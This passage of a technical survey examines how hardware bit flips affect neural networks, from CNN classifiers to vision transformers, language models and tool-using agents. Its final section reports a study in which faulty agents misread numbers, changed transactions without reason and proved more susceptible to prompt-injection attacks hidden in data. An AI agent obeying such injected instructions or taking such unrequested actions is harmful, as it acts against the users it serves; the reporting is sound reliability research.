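The share of vulnerable weights that Hong and colleagues found in AlexNet is a worst-case figure, about thirty times the average over all flips. But damage may not show in an average, because corrections can offset new mistakes. *Silent Blindness* (2026) reports that 72.3% of faults in a set of malware detectors changed both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, though individual predictions could still change. These detectors use decision trees, but the same offsetting can occur in a neural network's accuracy.

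The problem is worse for object detectors. Researchers usually score them by average precision, which pools the detected objects from all images and ranks them by confidence. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) shows that this score can understate or overstate the harm from a fault. A hundred false objects in one image can count as much as a few in each of many images. Even a large number of false objects hardly changes the score if they have low confidence, because they rank last, while a few with high confidence can lower it sharply.

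Qutub and colleagues propose counting corrupted images instead. An image is corrupted if the fault changes its number of missed objects or its number of false detections. They report severity separately: one bit flip added more than 100 false objects to an image, and another removed about 90% of the correct detections. However, an image is not counted if the fault removes one false object and creates another somewhere else, because neither number changes.

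### Thales: accuracy after a fault

An SDC rate measures how often a fault changes the answer. Tyagi and colleagues wanted to know how accurate a network is, on average, once a fault has occurred. They call this the resiliency accuracy:

RA = Σ p(j) × A(j)

Here j is a place where the fault can strike, p(j) is the probability that it strikes there, and A(j) is the network's accuracy if it does. Common software tools give every weight and activation the same probability. Tyagi and colleagues argue that this is wrong, because a value that stays in the chip's flip-flops longer is more likely to be hit. They assume that error correction protects the larger memories.

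To calculate p, they picture a grid with one row for each flip-flop and one column for each clock cycle. A fault is a pin dropped at random on the grid, and a value's probability is the share of cells it occupies. If all flip-flops are equally sensitive and always in use, this gives

p = layer's share of running time × share of flip-flops for this type of value ÷ number of such values in the layer

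Suppose a layer takes 20% of the running time and has 100,000 weights, on a chip where 30.56% of the flip-flops hold weights. Each weight then has a probability of

0.20 × 0.3056 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷

A weight's chance of being hit can vary widely between layers. In the detector YOLOv3, it was 60 times as high in the first convolutional layer as in the twelfth.

Tyagi and colleagues checked the method against a circuit simulation of a grid of 32 × 32 multiply-and-add units. They simulated all 2.6 billion possible faults for one small convolutional layer and random samples of faults for layers from larger networks. The calculated and simulated probabilities had a correlation of 0.9998. They also compared the resiliency accuracy for two whole networks. For ResNet-18, the simulation gave 88.4% and their method gave 87.0%, though they used only 20 images.

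The method gave much larger losses than ordinary software injection. AlexNet's accuracy after a fault was 11.4% below normal, while the software estimate of the loss was 0.7%. MobileNet lost 12.0% and YOLOv3 lost 8.2%.

Most of AlexNet's 11.4% accuracy loss comes from faults in global control flip-flops, which usually crash the accelerator, and Tyagi and colleagues score a crash as zero accuracy. These control flip-flops make up 11.3% of all flip-flops in NVDLA, almost the same as the loss, so about one fault in nine stops the network and most of the rest have little effect. When Tyagi and colleagues left out the control faults, accuracy was slightly higher than the software estimate, because a bit flip in a hardware flip-flop affects fewer outputs than one simulated in a weight.

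Thales corrects an omission, but it combines crashes and silent errors in one figure. A designer worried about wrong answers that nobody notices would need a separate figure for each.

The choice of measure can also change which network looks best. Tyagi and colleagues compared resiliency accuracy with failure rates for ten networks, counting a failure when accuracy fell by more than a threshold. The two measures ranked the networks similarly with a threshold of 20% (a correlation of −0.90), but the correlation was only −0.53 with a threshold of 40%.

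### Trucks, birds and dog breeds

None of the criteria so far takes into account what the wrong answer means. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, and a fault that changes the prediction from one breed to another counts as a changed top class, just like a fault that changes it from a truck to a bird. Chen and colleagues state in their TensorFI paper that they did not single out safety-critical outcomes.

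SDC-5 is a rough filter for similarity, since a network usually ranks related classes close together, but it does not test whether a fault is safe. In the constructed example, fault D changes the prediction from "truck" to "aeroplane". A self-driving car might ignore an aeroplane, but SDC-5 does not count the fault as harmful because "aeroplane" ranked fourth in the clean run.

Geissler and colleagues define risk as the probability of each kind of loss multiplied by its severity, summed over all kinds. They applied this definition to a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures from traffic cameras into 11 classes. They grouped the classes into vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, other road users such as cars, and background. A fault has severity 1 if it moves an object to a less vulnerable group, as when the network classifies a pedestrian as a car, and 0 otherwise.

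By this rule, up to about 41% of the SDCs from weight faults and 78% of those from activation faults were critical. Weight faults mostly pushed the answer towards "car", which is often harmless, while activation faults pushed it towards "background", which is always harmful. If the same critical shares applied to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, activation faults would have a higher rate of critical errors than weight faults (about 1.0% versus 0.7%), even though their SDC rate was lower (1.3% versus 1.8%).

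Researchers also disagree about false alarms. Geissler and colleagues treat a background object misclassified as a pedestrian as harmless, because the car would only be more cautious. Qutub and colleagues count every false object as potentially dangerous. The second view seems safer for a car on a motorway, where braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there could cause a collision.

### Faults compared with ordinary mistakes

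Networks make mistakes far more often without a fault than because of one, which raises the question of why they need protection from faults. Laskar and colleagues suspected that faults cause a different kind of mistake. A network on working hardware tends to confuse similar things, such as a bus and a tram, while a bit flip can produce any answer.

They tested 30 models: 13 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 12 on ImageNet and five on German traffic signs. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they sorted the classes by how a self-driving car should react to them. Supergroup A contains people, large animals, two-wheelers, four-wheelers and large structures, each as a separate group. Supergroup B contains classes such as household objects and small animals. A mistake is safety-critical if it moves an object's label from A to B or between groups within A. Classifying a boy as a car or a flower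 is critical, but classifying him as a girl is not. By these rules, faults D and E in the constructed example are critical and fault C is not.

The researchers first ran each model without faults on 10,000 images. They then flipped one random bit in the output of a random layer in each run. Between 96% and 99% of the flips left the prediction unchanged. The remaining ones were much more likely to be safety-critical than ordinary mistakes were:

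| Images | Critical share of fault-induced changes | Compared with ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | about 37% | 2.3 times as high |
| ImageNet | about 26% | 4.1 times as high |

The averages are more reliable than the figures for single models, some of which rest on only about 20 changed predictions.

If faults simply replaced the network's answer with a random class, the result for ImageNet would be almost the same. About 30% of the sampled images show something from Supergroup A. Nearly every random change to the predictions for those images would be critical, and no change for the other images would be, so slightly under 30% of all changes would be critical. The examples that Laskar and colleagues print also look random. Faults changed the prediction for a police van to tench, pencil sharpener, broccoli, husky and stethoscope.

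However, the two columns use different baselines. Laskar and colleagues compare ordinary mistakes with the true label, but they compare predictions made under a fault with the network's fault-free prediction. If the network mistakes a bridge for a tram and a fault corrects the prediction, the correction counts as safety-critical under their rules, because bridges (structures) and trams (four-wheelers) belong to different groups. Such corrections are too rare to explain a fourfold difference.

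A more serious limitation is that these are shares of misclassifications, not of all runs. ResNet50 gets 25.2% of the ImageNet pictures wrong without any fault. The ratio of 4.1 implies that about 6.3% of ordinary mistakes are critical, while 1.67% of faults changed one of its correct answers and about 26% of such changes are critical. With these averages, the chances of a critical error are:

ordinary mistake: 0.252 × 0.063 ≈ 1.6% of all pictures

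fault: 0.0167 × 0.26 ≈ 0.4% of the runs in which a fault occurs

Even when a fault occurs, it is less likely to cause a critical error than the network's own inaccuracy is, and almost all runs have no fault. Laskar and colleagues conclude that safety-critical networks probably need protection from hardware faults. That doesn't follow from their ratio alone, at least for a fault that spoils a single picture, because a car's tracking software can often smooth over one bad frame. The case for protection is stronger when a fault stays in memory. Laskar and colleagues did not corrupt weights, but Qutub and colleagues tested bits stuck at 1 on a video sequence, and some of these faults produced false objects that persisted from frame to frame and covered up to 83% of the image.

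## Why the studies disagree about which classifiers are fragile

The early studies disagree most about whether the choice of network matters, and scoring rules don't explain this disagreement. Li and colleagues found large differences in fragility between networks in 2017, as did Reagen and colleagues with Ares a year later. Hong and colleagues then found that in 18 of their 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable, which suggests that the choice hardly matters.

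### Three different measurements

The results can all be true, because the studies measured different things:

| Study | What it measured | What it corrupted | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | chance that one fault changes the top class | one value in an arithmetic unit or buffer | six formats |
| Reagen and colleagues | highest bit error rate with no loss of accuracy | many stored weights at once | mainly 16-bit fixed point |
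| Hong and colleagues | share of weights with at least one harmful bit | one stored weight | 32-bit floating point |

The share of weights that Hong and colleagues measured is nearly constant across networks because the errors behind it are so large that the outcome depends mostly on the weight's sign and on ReLU, which work much the same way in every network. In the 16-bit format that Ares used, a bit flip changes a weight by at most 4, so the network's properties matter more. The Ares threshold also falls as the number of stored bits grows, while a percentage of weights does not.

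The studies also sampled different parts of a network. AlexNet's first two layers perform roughly 45% of its multiplications but hold less than 1% of its weights. A fault in an arithmetic unit therefore often affects those layers, where local response normalisation shrinks large errors, but a fault in a random weight almost never does. This may be why AlexNet's SDC rate for single-precision datapath faults was only 0.38%, while 1.5% of random weight flips were harmful. NiN, which has no normalisation, had a datapath rate of 1.62%, much closer to the 1.5% for weight flips.

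### The gap between ConvNet and AlexNet

Even within the 2017 study, the difference between two networks depends heavily on the number format. The table gives the failure rates of the datapath in FIT:

| Format | ConvNet | AlexNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| single precision | 1.76 | 0.02 | about 90 |
| half precision | 0.91 | 0.009 | about 100 |
| 32-bit fixed point, 21 whole-number bits | 2.45 | 0.42 | about 6 |
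| 32-bit fixed point, 5 whole-number bits | 1.73 | 0.002 | about 900 |
| 16-bit fixed point, 5 whole-number bits | 0.84 | 0.002 | about 400 |

Changing the numeric precision can even reverse which of two networks fails more often. NiN had about three times CaffeNet's failure rate in single precision but a slightly lower rate than CaffeNet in half precision.

These rates also show how unusual ConvNet is. In a given format, every network runs on the same latches, so the failure rates are proportional to the SDC probabilities. AlexNet's 0.42 FIT corresponds to an SDC probability of 7.19%, so the latches would have a failure rate of about 5.84 FIT if every fault did harm. For ConvNet in single precision, this gives

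1.76 ÷ 5.84 ≈ 30%

The same calculation for ConvNet gives about 42% in the format with 21 whole-number bits and about 30% in each of the others. Its fragility varies by a factor of only about 1.4 across the formats, compared with 240 for AlexNet.

Only nine of the 32 bits (28%) in a single-precision number hold the sign or exponent. For 30% of flips to change ConvNet's prediction, either nearly every flip in those nine bits must have changed it, including flips that only remove one product from a sum, or many mantissa flips must have changed it too. The most likely explanation is that ConvNet's highest class scores were very close together on the test images. If so, ConvNet's result is weak evidence about small or shallow networks in general.

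### Later estimates side by side

In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues list the probability that a fault changes a network's output, taken from several studies. These are the entries for classifiers:

| Network | Images | Format | Where the fault was injected | Probability | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | ImageNet | single / half precision | latches and buffers | 0.0162 / 0.0028 | 2017 study |
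| AlexNet | ImageNet | single / half precision | latches and buffers | 0.0038 / 0.0032 | 2017 study |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | activations | 0.008 | PyTorchFI |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | activations | 0.007 | PyTorchFI |
| SqueezeNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | activations | 0.0035 | PyTorchFI |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | activations | 0.003 | PyTorchFI |
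| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | activations | 0.0025 | PyTorchFI |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 8-bit integer | activations | 0.0015 | PyTorchFI |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 32-bit fixed point | activations | 0.0104 | BinFI |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 32-bit fixed point | activations | 0.0032 | BinFI |
| VGG11 | traffic signs | 32-bit fixed point | activations | 0.001 | BinFI |

The entries for NiN and VGG11 differ in format, images, fault location and number of classes as well as in the network, so this list can't show that NiN is the most fragile network or VGG11 the safest. The values for AlexNet alone range from 0.0032 to 0.008, depending on how researchers tested it. Li and colleagues point out that the fault models and formats differ, and they conclude only that these networks mask most faults. The list also leaves out ConvNet, the most fragile network in the 2017 study.

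The retrospective's entries for BinFI also don't match the original results. In the BinFI experiments, 18.0% of the tested bits were critical in VGG11 and 9.1% in VGG16, but the retrospective gives 0.1% and 1.04%, which reverses the order of the two networks. The retrospective does not explain the difference, and until someone does, these entries are a poor basis for comparing networks.

The six 8-bit entries are the safest to compare with each other because they share a source, a format, a set of images and a type of fault. They still differ by a factor of about five, and it is unclear from these entries which feature of the networks causes the difference.

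### A statistical model of soft errors

One way to separate the features is with algebra. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, treat weights, activations and errors as independent random numbers that follow normal distributions centred on zero. They justify assuming normality with the central limit theorem, because an activation is a sum of many products and such sums tend towards a normal distribution.

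Their measure of damage is the relative error R, the typical size of the errors divided by the typical size of the correct values. Suppose each output of a layer is a sum of m products. Then

variance of the values after the layer = m × variance of the weights × variance of the values before it

variance of the errors after the layer = m × variance of the weights × variance of the errors before it

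Values and errors grow by the same factor, so R stays the same from layer to layer.

Huang and colleagues checked this on VGG-11 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs and integer formats. Wherever they injected the errors, R varied little across the layers that followed. R rose almost in proportion to the range of values the format covered. At the same bit error rate, 8-bit and 16-bit integers gave about the same R when they covered the same range. The longer format has twice as many flips, but the average squared error of each flip is half as large.

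The model can explain some apparent contradictions. Ares found that accuracy dropped sharply at a bit error rate of about 10⁻⁷, while another study found no loss below 10⁻⁵. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two studies quantised their networks.

The model's predictions of classifier accuracy were less reliable. They matched the simulations when Huang and colleagues ran one photograph 10,000 times, but not when they used 10,000 different photographs, because the model ignores differences between images. Huang and colleagues replaced the model with a curve fitted to four measured points.

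The assumptions suit a network with many moderate errors in integer values, but not one with a single flipped exponent bit, which produces one enormous error instead of a normal distribution of small ones. The algebra also leaves out ReLU and pooling, which can remove errors entirely.

### Depth and width

Li and colleagues say ConvNet is fragile partly because it has only three convolutional layers, while NiN has 12. But NiN was more fragile than the eight-layer AlexNet in single precision. Faults in ConvNet's first convolutional layer were about as harmful as faults in its third, even though faults in the first had more layers to pass through. In the 8-bit tests, ShuffleNet had nearly three times the error probability of ResNet50, although both have about 50 layers.

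If anything, extra layers make a network less tolerant of a given bit error rate. Bacellar and colleagues tested fully connected networks with one to six layers and found that the deeper ones lost accuracy sooner. In their model, each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by a factor λ² and adds new error from its own faulty weights:

error after = λ² × error before + new error

As depth increases, the total levels off if λ is below 1, grows linearly if λ is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if λ is larger.

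This does not contradict the constant R of Huang and colleagues, who followed errors from one layer at a time. When every layer has faults, their own formula adds the contributions:

R² = R₁² + R₂² + … + R_L²

If each layer contributes equally, doubling the number of layers raises R by about 41%. Greater depth may therefore reduce the bit error rate that a network can tolerate, even if it doesn't change the effect of a single fault.

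The depth test also changed the number of stored bits. If every hidden layer had 256 neurons, a digit classifier with six hidden layers would have about 2.6 times as many weights as one with a single hidden layer. The same error rate would then cause about 2.6 times as many bit flips, which could explain part of the result.

The number of bits matters even more in the width test. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy, while one with 64 remained robust. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to errors that add up across a neuron's many inputs. But the wide network has about 813,000 weights and the narrow one about 51,000, so the expected numbers of flips in the highest exponent bit are

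wide: 813,000 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 8

narrow: 51,000 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.5

The narrow network often has no such flip. This alone could explain most of the difference, and it fits Hong and colleagues' finding that doubling a network's width doesn't change the share of vulnerable weights.

### Normalisation

Li and colleagues credited local response normalisation with shrinking large errors. Batch normalisation shouldn't have this effect, because it relies on saved statistics. Hong and colleagues trained three pairs of networks that allow a fairly direct test of batch normalisation. Both networks in each pair used dropout, but only one used batch normalisation.

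Hong and colleagues trained three pairs of networks that allow a fairly direct test of batch normalisation. Both networks in each pair used dropout, but only one used batch normalisation.

| Network | Vulnerable weights, dropout only | With batch normalisation added |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST base | 49.35% | 50.97% |
| LeNet-5 | 45.06% | 49.02% |
| CIFAR-10 base | 40.54% | 45.96% |

The share rose in all three pairs, so batch normalisation gave no protection against weight faults in these networks.

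Batch normalisation also adds stored numbers that soft errors can corrupt. Hong and colleagues found that corrupting the saved averages and variances did negligible damage. This makes sense for the variances, because the network divides by their square root, so a very large variance only shrinks a feature to almost zero. The scale parameter, which multiplies the result, is more dangerous to corrupt. It was the most sensitive parameter in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, because its values are usually near 1, where a flip in the highest exponent bit can give infinity or "not a number".

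The evidence for local response normalisation is weaker than it looks, because it comes only from AlexNet and CaffeNet, which are nearly the same network.

### The number of classes

Li and colleagues suggest that ConvNet was fragile partly because it had only ten classes. The statistical model predicts the opposite, since every extra class is another competitor that an error might lift into first place. Suppose the correct class leads all the others by four times the typical error in a score. The model's formula then gives these chances that it stays in first place:

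| Classes | Chance of staying first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 98.3% |
| 1,000 | about 76% |

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by giving the same networks tasks with 2 to 1,000 classes. With fewer classes, accuracy was higher and fell more slowly as the bit error rate rose. This is better evidence than a comparison of ConvNet with AlexNet, which differ in almost every respect. But reducing the number of classes also makes the task easier, so the correct class may have outscored the others by a wider margin even before any errors occurred.

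The number of classes should matter much less when a fault scrambles the output completely, because accuracy then collapses whether there are ten classes or 1,000. That may be why Hong and colleagues found almost identical shares of vulnerable weights in AlexNet for CIFAR-10 (47.31%) and AlexNet for ImageNet (47.34%).

### Other images and tasks

The BinFI and Ranger experiments used only ten inputs per network. Thousands of injections with the same ten images give a precise result for those images, but they can't show how much the result would differ for others. The trouble Huang and colleagues had with 10,000 different photographs suggests that the differences can be substantial, at least for moderate errors.

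The effects of faults that produce enormous values probably depend less on the image. Hong and colleagues took VGG16 and ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, and reused their first ten layers in new networks for classifying traffic signs and flowers. They corrupted 1,000 weights in each layer. In the fixed layers, every weight that was vulnerable in the original network was also vulnerable in the new one. In the retrained layers, more than half of the vulnerable weights remained vulnerable. A list of vulnerable weights can therefore remain useful when both the images and the classes change.

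Comparisons within one network may also hold when the fault model changes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the relative vulnerability of a network's feature maps was similar under three error models. This result helps an engineer decide which parts to protect, but it doesn't show which of two networks is safer.

### Training and compression

Ordinary training choices such as dropout had little effect on the share of vulnerable weights, and training meant to reduce that share did so only moderately. Compression can have a much larger effect, but the studies disagree about whether it makes classifiers more or less fragile.

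Bacellar and colleagues found that networks with shorter number formats tolerated higher error rates. The accuracy of their floating-point networks collapsed at a bit error rate of about 10⁻⁵, while networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about 10⁻³. Networks with at least 90% of their weights removed also tolerated higher error rates than dense networks that took up the same amount of storage.

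Ribes, Malek and colleagues, in *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compressed three small classifiers in several ways, flipped one random bit at a time and averaged the loss of accuracy over 1,000 tests. These are the largest average losses for any layer of a CaffeNet trained on CIFAR-10, with faults in the weights or biases:

| Version of CaffeNet | Largest average loss, in percentage points |
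|---|---|
| all 32-bit floating-point versions | 0.53 |
| 8-bit | 10.39 |
| 8-bit and pruned | 40.50 |
| 8-bit, pruned and with shared weight values | 13.56 |

Ribes and colleagues conclude that single precision ensures a high level of fault tolerance, but the average accuracy loss of 0.53 points could come from rare flips that each do severe damage. If a bad flip reduces CaffeNet's accuracy from 81.3% to 10%, one such flip in about 135 would cause that average loss. This is roughly half the rate implied by the results of Hong and colleagues, so the two studies' floating-point results are fairly close.

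The 8-bit results are harder to reconcile. Short integers should look worse when researchers count damage per flip, because a random flip is more likely to hit the top bit and a network stored in short integers has fewer bits to hit. This can't explain an average loss of ten points from one flip, given that Hong and colleagues found no 8-bit weight in LeNet-5 whose corruption removed even 10% of the accuracy. Ribes and colleagues did not investigate the causes of the loss. They also injected faults only into the remaining weights of their pruned networks, each of which may matter more than a typical weight in a dense network.

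"8-bit" can also refer to different storage schemes. Many quantised networks store whole numbers and multiply a layer's weights by a shared floating-point scale. A flip in that scale changes every weight in the layer at once. Bacellar and colleagues calculate how rarely a random flip would hit these shared values. For a layer with 100,000 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset, the chance is

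40 ÷ 800,040 ≈ 0.005%, or one in 20,000

A bit flip in a shared value could ruin the whole layer, but such flips are rare enough that a sample of 1,000 can miss them. A fair comparison of formats has to include the shared values or state that the hardware protects them.

### An experiment that would separate the factors

The missing experiment would train a family of networks and vary each factor independently. It might use two depths, three kinds of normalisation (none, local response and batch) and two numbers of classes, which makes 12 designs. Training each design five times from different random starting points would show how much fragility varies by chance, and would require 60 networks.

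Every network should then receive the same kinds of fault in the same formats, with separate tests for stored weights and arithmetic units. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an SDC rate of 1% from one of 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 injections per network. With two formats and two fault locations, the total would be

60 × 2 × 2 × 7,700 ≈ 1.85 million predictions

This is less than twice the number of injections in the exhaustive BinFI test of AlexNet, so training the networks would probably take more computation than testing them. The injections should cover many images, and researchers should record the gap between the two highest class scores on each clean image. They could then tell whether a network like ConvNet is fragile because of its design or because its two highest scores are close.

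Studies should also report damage per fault and damage per bit error rate. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) does this for two quantised ten-class networks, plotting accuracy against both the number of faults and the fault rate. Using both scales shows whether a larger network is more easily disrupted or just has more bits for particles to hit.

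## Whether the findings hold for transformers and language models

Nearly all the networks in the early studies were convolutional. Transformers, introduced in 2017, have since replaced convolutional networks in many vision tasks and are the basis of today's language models. Transformers handle large errors differently than convolutional networks do.

### How transformers differ from convolutional classifiers

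A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are patches of a picture or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

The attention part lets tokens exchange information. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares the queries with the keys, and mixes the values accordingly:

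attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the comparisons into shares between 0 and 1. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, using a smooth activation function such as GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. Like ReLU, they leave large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduce large negative ones almost to zero.

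Each part adds its result to the token's list instead of replacing the list. Before each part, layer normalisation usually divides a copy of the list by the typical size of its entries. Unlike batch normalisation, it calculates this size afresh for every token, so a huge value increases its own divisor, as in AlexNet's local response normalisation. If a fault raises one of n entries to an enormous value M, the typical size becomes about M ÷ √n, and the faulty entry comes out as

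M ÷ (M ÷ √n) = √n

If one entry M in a token's list of 768 is far larger than the rest, layer normalization turns it into about 28, however large M was. The other entries shrink almost to zero, so the token loses most of its information. The original list still contains M, so the same thing happens in every later block.

A language model also produces its output in steps. In the "prefill" stage, it processes the whole prompt and stores the keys and values in a memory area called the KV cache. It then generates tokens one at a time, and each token, even a wrong one, becomes part of the input for all later ones.

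### Vision transformers

Vision transformers are the easiest to compare with the early studies because they also classify images. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023), Xue, Liu and colleagues tested four of them and two convolutional ResNets on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. All six networks used 8-bit integers. The researchers flipped random bits in the results of multiplications and additions.

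ResNet18 began to lose accuracy at a bit error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two of the transformers, Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24, began to lose accuracy at about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and then declined more gradually. Swin-T withstood about three times the error rate that ResNet18 did while performing about 2.5 times as many multiplications, so it tolerated roughly seven times as many flips.

To find the weak points, Xue and colleagues protected one component at a time and measured how much accuracy recovered. Protecting the feed-forward parts helped most. They suggest that attention is less vulnerable because the softmax keeps its outputs between 0 and 1, so an error in comparing patches can make the network attend to the wrong patch but can't produce a huge number. The feed-forward part also does more of the arithmetic. It holds about two-thirds of the weights in a standard block and receives a correspondingly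 large share of the bit flips.

Researchers have also tested vision transformers on real hardware. Roquet, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models*, ran 12 of them on two generations of Nvidia GPU, with more than 70 hours in a neutron beam. Their correction method, tuned on the maximum corrupted values, repaired 90.7% of critical failures and added as little as 5.61% to the running time. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, took the same approach with Google's small accelerator.

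### Language-model studies and their criteria

The language-model studies below all simulated their faults. Chai and colleagues corrupted GPU instructions. Two broad studies tested single answers. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, injected more than 13 million faults. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, built a tool called LLMFI that can place a fault in a chosen stage of text generation. In October 2026, two groups published closer studies of the consequences. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, sorted the faulty text by type, and Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested models that carry out tasks with software tools.

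| Study | Main models | Fault | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues | six, with 0.12 to 3.2 billion parameters | one to eight flips in GPU registers | any changed token, or a crash |
| Sun and colleagues | three general models, with 7 to 8 billion | one or two flips in an activation, or two in a weight | a wrong answer or a lower quality score |
| Huang, Di and Li | three, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion | one flip in an activation or a weight | lower accuracy |
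| Wen and colleagues | several, with 1 to 8 billion | many flips across the weights | a wrong answer, sorted by type |
| Rubey and colleagues | three, with 27 to 30 billion | two flips in one weight | a failed task, extra cost or an unsafe action |

Counting any changed token is the strictest of these criteria. If a fault turns "the answer is 12" into "the result is 12", Chai and colleagues count it as silent data corruption, but a test that checks only the final answer does not. The strict rule works only if the faulty and clean runs use identical set-ups. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a different batch size or number of GPUs can change a model's responses without any fault.

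Even by the strict rule, silent errors were uncommon. Chai and colleagues found 200 in what appear to be 18,000 single-fault runs, or about 1.1%. Crashes were far more frequent. Together, crashes and changed tokens affected 21.7% of runs with one fault and 85.6% of runs with eight. If each fault acted independently, eight faults should affect

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 86%

so there is little sign that faults make each other worse.

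Sun and colleagues scored answers against the correct ones and found that each fault reduced the model's performance by an average of 2.28% of its normal level. The largest loss, 13.09%, came from faults in the weights of Qwen2.5-7B when it was solving school mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues dispute an earlier conclusion, drawn from models with fewer than 223 million parameters, that language models are quite resilient. Whether a 2% average loss counts as resilient is partly subjective, but a minority of faults ruin the output completely, which the average does not show.

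### Faults during text generation

How much a fault matters depends on when it occurs. Huang, Di and Li separated the first new token from the rest of the prefill stage and injected one fault per run. These are the average accuracies of their three models when the fault hit an activation:

| Task | No fault | Prefill | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.71% | 82.81% | 79.47% | 83.71% |
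| HumanEval (writing code) | 42.43% | 40.18% | 38.48% | 41.99% |

In BoolQ, the first generated token is the answer, so faults after that token can't change it. The first-token stage is also more sensitive than prefill, probably because the model processes only the last token of the prompt in that stage, so every fault hits the token that determines the answer. During prefill, most faults hit other tokens.

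These figures measure the harm per fault, but the risk in use also depends on when faults occur. A particle can strike at any time, and a model writing a long answer spends most of its time on later tokens. Huang, Di and Li found that, among these later tokens, the earlier ones were more sensitive to faults. They also injected 100 faults at each of a series of steps in one mathematics problem. Faults at most steps had little effect, but those at two steps reduced accuracy by up to 10%. They suspect that such steps produce tokens on which the rest of the reasoning depends, such as numbers.

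A language model feeds the tokens it generates back in as input, which can spread an error to later tokens. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a plus sign became a minus sign and led to a wrong final answer. On average, performance fell 3.2% below normal on tasks that require generated text, compared with 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks.

But later tokens can also correct a mistake. When Sun and colleagues let models reason step by step, activation faults during the reasoning barely changed their accuracy on mathematics problems. The same models lost more accuracy when told to give only the final answer. However, long reasoning takes more time, which exposes the model to more particles, and an experiment with one fault per run doesn't account for the added exposure.

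### From logical errors to gibberish

Wen and colleagues use "hallucination" for any faulty text and distinguish four types: logical errors in otherwise coherent text, drift into another language, answers that stop too early, and meaningless tokens. As they raised the bit error rate in the weights, the dominant type shifted from logical errors to meaningless tokens. In mathematics, language drift and early stopping appeared in between. In programming tasks the shift was abrupt, and above a rate of 10⁻⁹ all the faulty outputs were meaningless.

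Converting rates into flips helps to explain this threshold. If a model with 7 billion parameters stores each in 16 bits, a rate of 10⁻⁹ gives

7,000,000,000 × 16 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 112 flipped bits

About seven of them would hit a number's highest exponent bit. At 10⁻¹⁰, the expected number is 0.7, so the collapse begins roughly where such flips become likely.

The logical errors at the lowest rates are harder to interpret. At 10⁻¹², such a model would have no flipped bits in about nine runs out of ten. Unless the researchers excluded problems that the model gets wrong even without flipped bits, most of these errors are probably ordinary mistakes.

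### Agents

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools and uses the results to choose its next action. It has more opportunities than a chatbot to detect a mistake, but also more ways to do harm. Rubey and colleagues ran 6,814 agent tasks, over 4,300 of them with two random bit flips in one weight that stayed in place for the whole task.

The most obvious failure was a "token storm", in which the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit. In AgentDojo, a test with several rounds of tool use, storms occurred in 11.3% of faulty runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 4.8% with Granite4.1-30B and 1.3% with Qwen3.8-27B. No agent recovered from a storm, but the two Qwen models still completed the task in about a quarter of the runs with a badly formed tool call, for example by detecting that nothing had changed and trying again.

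The faults probably did not cause all of those bad calls. Qwen3.8-27B made them in 61.4% of its faulty runs, although most random two-bit faults miss the highest exponent bit. The recovery rates may therefore partly measure how well agents recover from their ordinary errors.

Faults also made agents more expensive to run. On smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but its average output grew by 51.3%. Across the three sets of tasks, token storms accounted for 96% of the extra tokens. A limit on repeated tokens would presumably prevent much of this increase.

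Fluent but wrong actions are more worrying, because a check for gibberish doesn't catch them. Rubey and colleagues describe agents that misread a number, changed a transaction without reason or sent a warning to the wrong person. The researchers also tested whether attackers could manipulate the agents through instructions hidden in the data. On average, faults changed the attackers' success rate by less than two percentage points. But one fault had let an attack succeed, and when the researchers replayed it on all the AgentDojo tasks, the success rate rose from 31% to 43%. The agent did its normal work about as well as before, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault.

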